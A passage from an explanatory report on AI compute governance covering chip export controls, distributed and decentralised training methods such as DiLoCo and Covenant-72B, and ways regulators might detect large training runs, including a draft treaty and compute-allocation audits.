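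Opponents of the controls reply that Chinese labs learned to build strong models with less computing power because chips were scarce. They usually cite DeepSeek's V3. In a newer example, Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model released in November 2026, perform as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The controls also give Huawei a protected home market, since Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s there and has told its investors to expect no revenue from China. Beijing opposes the controls on other grounds, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

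Efficiency gains are a weaker argument against export controls than they seem. Methods that save compute help a developer do more with the chips it has, but they work just as well for a company with ten times as many. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so rivals with more hardware can copy them and stay ahead. The spread of these methods also makes fixed compute thresholds less effective, because more capable models can then be trained with less compute than the threshold.

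The argument about domestic chips is harder to answer. A factory, once built, keeps producing after the controls end, and its customers may not return to Nvidia. The United States has responded by restricting China's access to the memory, foreign factories and machines it needs to make its own chips. This can slow the growth of a Chinese chip industry, but it also gives the Chinese government more reason to fund one. The high cost of the Inner Mongolia site suggests that the restrictions were still having an effect when Huawei built it. They would have to keep working for years to justify giving China this added incentive to build its own industry.

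### The chip provisions in the defence bill

Congress is trying to write some of these controls into law. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to include three measures on chips in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Politico reporting cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, which both chambers must pass before it goes to the president.

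The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also covers remote access to overseas data centres and would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track the location or inventory of chips they send abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced the bill's proposed ban on servicing machines already in China with a requirement to get American permission.

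The Overwatch Act would change little at first for Blackwell chips, because BIS already bars their sale to Chinese companies. It would mainly take the decision about whether to allow those sales away from the administration for 18 months. Without the act, BIS could loosen the ban on its own, as it did for the H200 in January.

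## Training one model across many sites

Renting from several unconnected data centres, each just below the American remote-access limit, helps a developer only if it can train a single model across them. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, usually over fast private fibre. In decentralised training, many independent owners pool their hardware, usually over the public internet. Both use the same methods, but they differ greatly in how much hardware they can combine.

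### Why training has favoured a single cluster

The simplest way to divide a training run is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that show how to change each parameter to reduce the model's error. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same change to every copy before the next batch starts. Each group has to wait for the average before it continues, because otherwise the copies would start to differ.

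A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has parameters, so these exchanges are enormous. Epoch AI works out what they would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters in total, over a home internet connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. At 32 bits per number, sending a gradient and receiving the average takes

2 × (6.71 × 10¹¹) × 32 ÷ (6 × 10⁷) ≈ 716,000 seconds

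or about 8 days. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates:

235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

This is communication time alone, so faster chips would not shorten it. In a data centre, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second with each other (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026). Even the links between servers are thousands of times as fast as the home connection, and a large cluster has thousands of them.

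Constant waiting also means that one broken chip stops all the others. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1-405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. In a cluster, engineers swap in a spare machine and restart from a saved copy of the model. Over the internet, where participants can leave every few minutes, a run that had to restart each time would make little progress.

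### Fewer, smaller and better-timed updates

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which lets each group train alone for a while. All groups start a round with the same parameters, θ. Each takes H ordinary training steps on its own data without contacting the others, and ends with slightly different parameters, θₘ. The groups then calculate their average change,

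Δ = average of (θ − θₘ) over all groups

and treat Δ as if it were one large gradient. An "outer" optimiser uses it to update the shared parameters, and the next round starts from there. The outer optimiser has momentum, meaning that it also keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. This gives a much better model than simply averaging the copies, according to Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

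The original DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps per round with only a small loss of quality. In Epoch AI's example, that would cut 5,000 years to 10.

Developers can also make each update smaller. INTELLECT-1 sent its updates with 8 bits per number instead of 32, and later methods use 4 or fewer. Another saving comes from sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that combined both. Its method, SparseLoCo, divides an update into blocks of up to 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position in the block. The saving is

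(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each group stores what it left out and adds most of it to its next update, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. With this compression and 500 local steps, the 5,000 years of communication would shrink to less than a month. Nobody has shown that the combination works on a model that large. Covenant-72B used only 30 local steps, which would still leave more than a year of communication in Epoch AI's example.

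Plain DiLoCo leaves its connections idle during the local steps and then overloads them during the exchange. INTELLECT-1's chips worked for 38 minutes and then waited seven or eight minutes for the exchange to finish. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different steps. A group keeps training while a fragment is in transit and merges the result a few steps later. The total traffic stays the same, but a much slower connection can carry it and the chips spend less time waiting.

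Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 method, also removes the need for the groups to keep pace with one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. Douillard and colleagues tested it by simulating hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. Standard training did useful work only 58 per cent of the time, even when it could drop failed machines and carry on. Eight decoupled groups did so 88 per cent of the time. The resulting model, with 5 billion parameters, scored about the same on text tests (69.8 against 69.7). It took about 3 × 10²² FLOP to train, half as much as INTELLECT-1 and less than a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold, so the method has not been publicly tested at the scale where companies would most want it.

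### Splitting the model and scattering the attempts

DiLoCo requires every group to hold the whole model, which rules out most home computers. Pipeline parallelism instead gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. One machine runs the first layers and passes the results to the next, and the corrections travel back along the same chain. This method suits large models better than small ones, because doubling the width of the layers roughly doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the work each machine does between messages.

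Pluralis Research used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, with several machines holding copies of each stage, and compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold. When a machine left, the system sent its work to another copy of the same stage. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, processed 500 billion tokens. The final loss was close to that of a comparison run in a data centre.

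Per unit of computing power, the run was 63 per cent as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre, a good result for hardware that people could switch off at any moment. But its total throughput was tiny, at about 170,000 tokens per second. About 22 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would match that for a model of this size.

In this design no contributor ever holds the complete model. That could make it hard to identify the developer, on whom all the compute thresholds in law place their duties. In this run the developer was still fairly easy to identify, because Pluralis operated the service that admitted machines and the one that saved copies of the model. Kryś and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that no training system was fully decentralised yet, though some companies were aiming for it.

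Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pre-training. A machine that generates attempts at problems needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text, so it exchanges far less data than one that calculates gradients. It can also work with a copy that is two to five updates old, which gives it time to download the next one in the background. Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model, QwQ-32B, with more than 800 machines generating attempts. The company discarded any group of attempts that had all scored the same, since the model could learn nothing from them. As a result, generation took about four times as much compute as training.

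Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from. The cause may be the reinforcement learning itself rather than its distribution across sites, but INTELLECT-2 is not evidence that distributed training produces a good model. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting. Still, if most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating outputs, developers that rely more on reinforcement learning can place a larger share of their total compute almost anywhere.

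### The price in extra compute

DiLoCo changes the training process, so dividing the same compute among more groups usually gives a slightly worse model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four and eight groups. From its data, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

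To extrapolate, Epoch AI's article in effect assumes that every further eightfold increase in groups multiplies the cost by 1.5 again. The number 10,000 is 8 multiplied by itself about 4.43 times, so

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

A run spread over 10,000 groups would then need six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model.

This figure is very uncertain, since the measurements stop at eight groups. The penalty also shrank as the models grew. With eight groups, the loss was higher than in standard training by 3.9 per cent for the smallest model but only 1.1 per cent for the one with 2.4 billion parameters. In the same data, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters in standard training took about 3.4 times as much compute and lowered the loss from 2.460 to 2.326. At that rate, closing a gap of 1.1 per cent would take about 1.26 times as much compute. Starting from 1.26 instead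 of 1.5, the same extrapolation gives a penalty of 2.8 at 10,000 groups, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

The true penalty could also be higher than 6. Batches can only usefully be so large, so adding groups leaves each with a smaller share. If 10,000 groups divided DeepSeek's largest batch equally, each would get about 6,300 tokens per step. Nobody knows how well DiLoCo works under those conditions. With two groups, there may be no penalty. Charles and colleagues trained a 2.4-billion-parameter model in two groups, and it came out slightly better than with standard training.

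A compute threshold counts wasted operations as well as useful ones, so it is stricter for training spread across many sites. If distributed training needs 1.5 times as much compute to match centralised training, a model trained across sites with 10²⁵ FLOP would be as good as a centralised one trained with 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

### A company linking its own data centres

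A large company can avoid the penalty by building connections fast enough for ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which also calls this case "decentralized", describes a network of data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The data centres would together draw 10 gigawatts, enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

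The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, and each batch takes about 4.8 seconds to process. Signals take 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the gradients takes about another 190 milliseconds, assuming each link carries 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Each exchange therefore adds less than 5 per cent to the time per batch, or at most five days to the whole run. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for building the data centres, excluding chips.

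Companies already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's earlier Gemini 1.5 also used more than one data centre, according to Kryś and colleagues, although the distances are not public. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 GPUs, half of them 1,000 kilometres from the rest, and kept over 96 per cent of the speed it had reached at a single site. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on the networks to connect them.

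Companies still prefer a single large campus when they can get enough electricity for it. Long links can fail, and a network across several states needs permits in all of them. A future training method might also need more communication than long links can carry but a single campus could handle. But American grid operators take more than 55 months to process requests for 200 megawatts or more, and utilities are reluctant to build for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several sites once they need more than 10 gigawatts.

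Linking sites of this size would do little to get around a cluster threshold. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan would hold about 110,000 chips, each faster than an H100, so all 23 sites would have exceeded the reporting level in Executive Order 14110. A company that needs only 10²⁶ operations has no need to link sites, because one cluster well below the reporting level is enough. Linking is much more useful for getting around a low limit, such as the 760 H100s in the American remote-access rule.

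### Independent owners pooling hardware

Covenant-72B is the largest completed decentralised training run on record. The company Covenant AI trained the 72.7-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Anyone could join without approval. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round (16.9 on average), and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

An open run has to deal with participants who cheat or send faulty work. Covenant AI used a validator program to measure how much each update in a sample reduced the model's error. The program gave a negative score to any participant whose update helped more on random text than on the text that participant was assigned, which is a sign of copying. Participants with good scores earned rewards through the Bittensor blockchain.

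Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips, which ruled out home computers. The chips trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were training 94.5 per cent of the time. Lidin and colleagues say that participants used at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but at those speeds the exchange would take longer than 70 seconds. Even after compression, an update to the whole model is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload. Downloading everyone else's updates would take about ten minutes. The timings make sense if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would mean connections eight times as fast as stated.

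The table compares the decentralised models with models trained on single clusters, using scores from the same report and compute calculated with C = 6ND. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four possible answers, so random guessing gives a score of about 25. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
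|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience (early version) | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | In one cluster | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 |
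| K2 | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 did clearly worse than LLaMA-2-7B, which used only 40 per cent more compute. Consilience, from the company Nous Research, scored no better than guessing on MMLU despite using almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B did much better than both and about as well as K2, an open model of similar size. After tuning for conversation, it scored lower than K2 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics (63.9 against 79.0), but was better at following instructions.

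The comparison with the LLaMA models favors Covenant-72B because Covenant AI could use better training data that became available after Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that data and training recipes differ among the models, so the scores cannot isolate the effect of training over the internet. But the scores show that the effect was not disastrous, which the two earlier runs had left in doubt.

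No larger decentralised run appears to have finished since the Covenant-72B report in March 2026. Pluralis-8B, published in July, took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of Covenant's total. The largest open project of the year used a single donated cluster instead. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times Covenant's total. Pre-training was due to finish on 1 December.

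Marin's cluster has 792 chips, in 11 racks of 72, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Covenant-72B used about 135 chips on average if each participant brought the minimum of eight. Per chip, the two runs used about the same amount of training compute, 3 to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Covenant's scattered chips were therefore about as productive as chips in one place, and its total compute was smaller because it had far fewer of them.

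### Will pooled hardware catch up?

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs about a factor of 1,000 behind the largest frontier runs. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020 and frontier runs about 5-fold, so the gap was closing by a factor of 4 each year. At those rates, catching up takes

log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5.0 years

which would be the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. Either number is defensible. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the decentralised runs that Epoch AI counts as the largest range from 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³, so the gap is somewhere between 800 and 8,000.

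The growth rate matters more than the starting gap, and 20-fold a year looks too high for the recent past. That average includes the early years, when projects were so small that multiplying their compute by 20 took little hardware. INTELLECT-1 finished in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, which used eight times as much compute, finished about 16 months later. That is about 5-fold growth a year, the same as at the frontier, and the gap will not close if both continue at that rate. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but no larger run has appeared since March, which is another reason to doubt the 20-fold rate.

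Epoch AI has a different reason for doubting that decentralised runs will catch up this decade: owners may not be willing to pool enough hardware. It uses two earlier projects to estimate how much they might pool.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that uses people's computers to simulate how proteins move, peaked briefly in 2020 at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That is about 30 times the rate implied by the batch sizes and timings of Covenant-72B. (Epoch AI's figure for the Covenant network, 9 × 10¹⁷, seems about ten times too high.) In 100 days, a network the size of Folding@home could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to pass the EU's threshold but only a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the machines would run at their full Folding@home speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, the total would be 8.4 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold. Kryś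 and colleagues also warn that the speeds do not translate directly, because training is a very different kind of work from protein simulation.

Bitcoin shows how much hardware a network can attract by paying people to run it. Its specialised machines together cost about $30 billion. They cannot train a model, but the same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could perform a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is six times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 6,000 times that used for Covenant-72B.

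Growth of 20-fold a year would use up this room in about three years. By then the frontier, growing 5-fold a year from Grok 4, would have reached about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still 20 times higher than the largest decentralised runs. After that, decentralised runs could grow only as fast as chips get cheaper or owners invest more. Epoch AI thinks the fast growth could last three to six years, but to last longer than three it would have to slow, which would also delay catching up. The penalty for training in many groups would widen the gap.

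Alexander Long of Pluralis Research is more hopeful about the Bitcoin example. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), he estimates that the network used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the 240 megawatts needed for the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. In his view, a network that pays its members could assemble far more computing power than any company and train better models, even if it used the hardware less efficiently.

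Cost is the better measure. A gigawatt of AI hardware costs about as much as the entire Bitcoin network, so 17 gigawatts would cost roughly 17 times what Bitcoin miners have invested. The companies have also grown since 2024, and one site, Colossus 2, now has about three times the computing power that Meta was planning to buy. Plenty of chips are outside the largest sites, but their owners can rent them out, so a decentralised project has to offer them a better deal than renting. A large company has no reason to join, since it can copy any useful method and use it in its own data centres.

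Decentralised runs can matter for regulation without catching up to the frontier, because the legal thresholds are fixed. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 208 times. If the compute used in decentralised runs grows 20-fold a year, they would reach the EU threshold in spring 2027 and the American one around the end of that year. If it grows 5-fold a year, they would reach the two thresholds in early 2028 and mid-2029.

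The hardware for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run is nearly within reach. At the speed Covenant's participants achieved, about 290 participants with eight B200s each could complete the run in 100 days. The method would need some changes, because every participant in Covenant downloads every other participant's update. With 290 participants, each would download nearly 600 gigabytes per round, and the exchange would take almost as long as the training. A different way of averaging could reduce the traffic, as INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B show on a smaller scale. Finding 2,300 scarce chips and paying their owners for three months would probably be harder than changing the method.

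## Detecting large training runs

If several hundred owners pooled their chips and trained a model above the EU's threshold, the European Commission would need someone to tell it. So far, governments have mostly waited for developers to report large training runs. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures from developers and had no independent technical way to check them. Authorities have other possible sources, but most require someone's cooperation and reveal information that companies or their customers want to keep private.

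| Source | What an authority learns | Who must cooperate | Cost in privacy or secrecy | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Planned and finished runs, with their compute | Developers | Commercial plans | In force in the EU |
| Checks on cloud customers | Who rents many chips, and for how long | Cloud providers | Customers' identities and owners | Partly in force, through the American remote-access rule |
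| Registers of clusters | Where clusters are and who owns them | Cluster owners | A list of sites that would interest spies | Part of Executive Order 14110 until 2025; now only proposed |
| Power and satellite data | Position and rough size of large sites | Electricity companies, or nobody | Little for large sites | Available now |
| Chip registries | Who has each chip | Chip makers, sellers and owners | A record of every sale | Proposed |
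| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is | Chip makers and owners | Owners' whereabouts | Proposed; a bill before Congress would require exporters to track chips |
| Workload records | Whether chips are training models or running them | Whoever operates the chips | Customers' activities and, in some designs, code and data | Billing records exist; independent audits are proposed |
| Inspections | Which chips are on a site and what they are doing | Site owners and their governments | Trade and military secrets | The EU can inspect models; routine visits to data centres are proposed |
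| Whistleblowers | Plans and undeclared work | Employees | Confidential information leaves the company | California law protects them |

### Reports and rental records

A developer's own report costs the authority almost nothing and can arrive before training begins. But it can be wrong even without bad intent, for example if the developer forgets to count its private synthetic data.

Cloud providers have better records because they need them for billing. They know which chips a customer rents and for how many hours, how the chips are connected, and how much power they draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today. It also describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the threshold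 were 10²⁶ operations, or about 70 million H100-hours, a provider might send its first warning at 7 million and call the regulator at 35 million.

Detecting training runs through cloud providers would work well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. It would miss much of what Google, Meta and SpaceXAI do, because they own large data centres. Each provider also sees only its own customers.

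Records of chip-hours are of little use unless the provider knows who the customer is. The American remote-access rule already requires foreign data centres to find out who ultimately owns the companies that rent from them. Such checks also burden ordinary customers, since a small firm that rents chips for drug research may have to name its investors to a much larger company.

### Finding the machines

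A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 125 megawatts, and a cluster of 1,000 draws a little over 1 megawatt. Electricity companies meter this power, and satellites can photograph the buildings and detect their heat in infrared. A foreign intelligence agency can find the largest sites without the owner's help. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

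Power data show how big a site is but not what it is computing. Training the open language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts, but a climate model or a chemistry simulation might use the same amount. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that measured how often a search based on power use would raise false alarms.

An authority could learn about smaller sites from a register of clusters, provided that their owners signed up. It would need to check that register against another record, such as a chip registry in which chip makers list every chip's serial number and owners report each sale and the chip's eventual destruction. The authority could then subtract the chips in registered clusters from the chips sold and ask what had happened to the rest. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies make them. Old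 ones are harder because the industry had already sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and smuggled chips are the least likely to have accurate paperwork.

Location verification would show whether a chip is where its owner claims. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* describes a version in which a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. With several servers, the authority can narrow the area enough to confirm that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is in Malaysia, but it can't tell what the company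 is using the chip for.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

Training a model and running one put different loads on a chip's processor, memory and network connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software that looked for these differences identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, in tests on data from a research cluster.

Even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms if training runs are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it finds 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so about five in six alarms are false. An authority could reduce the number of false alarms by looking only at very large jobs. The bigger worry is that the tests used cooperative operators, and nobody had systematically tested the software against people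 trying to fool it.

A newer method measures the electric current that a GPU draws and compares it with a reference recording of the work its operator has declared. In tests reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the periods in which the GPU was doing undeclared training. Its weak point is that a corrupt reference recording can make the check fail without any sign, so inspectors would have to control the recording as well as the sensor.

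Meters inside the chips could count operations directly. An H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from changing the numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure system, and that the system would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the work began in January 2027, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

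### Inspectors and informants

Staffing is a poor reason not to inspect the largest AI data centres. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. About 20 AI data centres had passed the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 by the end of May 2026, so the same arrangement would have taken about 40 inspectors. They would not have to study every job. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests starting with the jobs that use the most compute and auditing whether they are research into more capable AI.

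Chip owners have more reason to object to inspections, because an inspector who can tell what a training run is for has probably learned something a competitor would pay for. Many governments also have chips at military sites, which gives them another reason to object.

Employees can reveal a company's intentions, which sensors can't measure. Developing a leading model involves many people. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 named 470 contributors, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Scher and colleagues propose offering whistleblowers money and asylum, which goes well beyond California's protection against retaliation. But informants can be mistaken or hold grudges, so their reports are better treated as reasons to inspect than as proof. Small projects also have fewer people who might report them.

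### A treaty with a limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, combine nearly all these methods in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. They believe that AI far more capable than people could wipe out humanity, so they want to stop its development, where the existing laws mostly ask for information. Their limits are accordingly low:

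| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, if added to a model from before the treaty | Banned |

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.1-405B would have been illegal, and training INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B would have required approval.

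The treaty also has a limit on hardware. Any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored building. The authors chose this size to match the limits on training. Using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

At that speed, they would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

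Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely own that many. But with each new generation, it takes fewer chips to reach the limit. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips is equivalent to about 164 H100s, ten times the limit. Each participant in Covenant-72B had to provide eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so all of them would have come under the treaty.

Countries would have 120 days to find their clusters and register the location, number, type and serial numbers of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had seen them destroyed. The treaty's technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

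A university with 64 H100s might want to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. That takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, or two weeks on its cluster. The university would first have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to visit the site and approve the run in writing. The university could use only methods on an approved list, and if the model began to show worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

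Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, and the university would log who looked at what. Still, it would have to show its unpublished work to officials of two governments, at least one of them foreign. Military and intelligence sites would get more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, which Scher and colleagues admit other countries might find unfair. They also accept that inspections could leak secrets and that a government could abuse its new powers over chips and researchers. But they think uncontrolled development carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a handful of people could come to control a superintelligent system.

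The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. AI chips are far more scattered. If only a tenth of the nearly 6 million H100-equivalents outside the five biggest owners were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have about 6,000 clusters to watch. The proposed treaty's technical body could reduce this number by ordering countries to merge small sites. Clusters too small to detect by satellite or power meter would have to be found through sales records, police work and informants, and the treaty would depend on each government searching its own territory honestly. Because a government might deliberately search badly, the proposal includes challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site in another.

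They acknowledge that there is no political will for such a treaty yet, so they also set out smaller steps towards it, beginning with voluntary openness between countries.

### Accounts for a whole company

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a research group, propose auditing companies instead of sites. Each AI company would regularly publish accounts of how it uses all its compute, much as it publishes financial accounts. The plan is meant to let companies slow AI down by moving chips from research to other work, and to let their competitors check that they have done so.

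The company first logs every job. For a research job, it records the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any other jobs it started. For a customer's job, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the conversation will later be used for training. Next, the company converts all its chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. Chips that are switched off or waiting count as idle.

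Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks. In their invented example, capabilities work takes 66 per cent of the company's compute before the slowdown and 20 per cent after it, while the share for serving customers rises from about a fifth to about half. The company also describes about 30 of its other research projects, chosen at random, so that outsiders can judge whether they belong outside the capabilities category. An independent auditor checks the accounts.

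Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that the auditor must check both that the compute in a company's records went where the company claims and that the company has no compute outside those records. The records are useful only for the first check. For the second, the auditor would need evidence from elsewhere, such as cloud bills, chip sales and electricity meters.

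The accounts raise fewer diplomatic problems than the treaty because no foreign inspectors enter the building, but the auditor would see most of what the company's researchers are working on. Customers would also lose some privacy, although some have contracts that forbid the company to keep their conversations, so an auditor could count that work but not read it.

Larsen and Dean do not think the basic version of their system could withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat. They claim that further safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. No company has run the system, so that figure is closer to a design target than a measured accuracy. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they explain that they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail.

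OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the 6 per cent error applies to a company's total compute, it would amount to about 104,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had cut capabilities work from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but could not rule out an unreported model above the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The accounts are better suited to Dean and Larsen's purpose than to enforcing a compute threshold.

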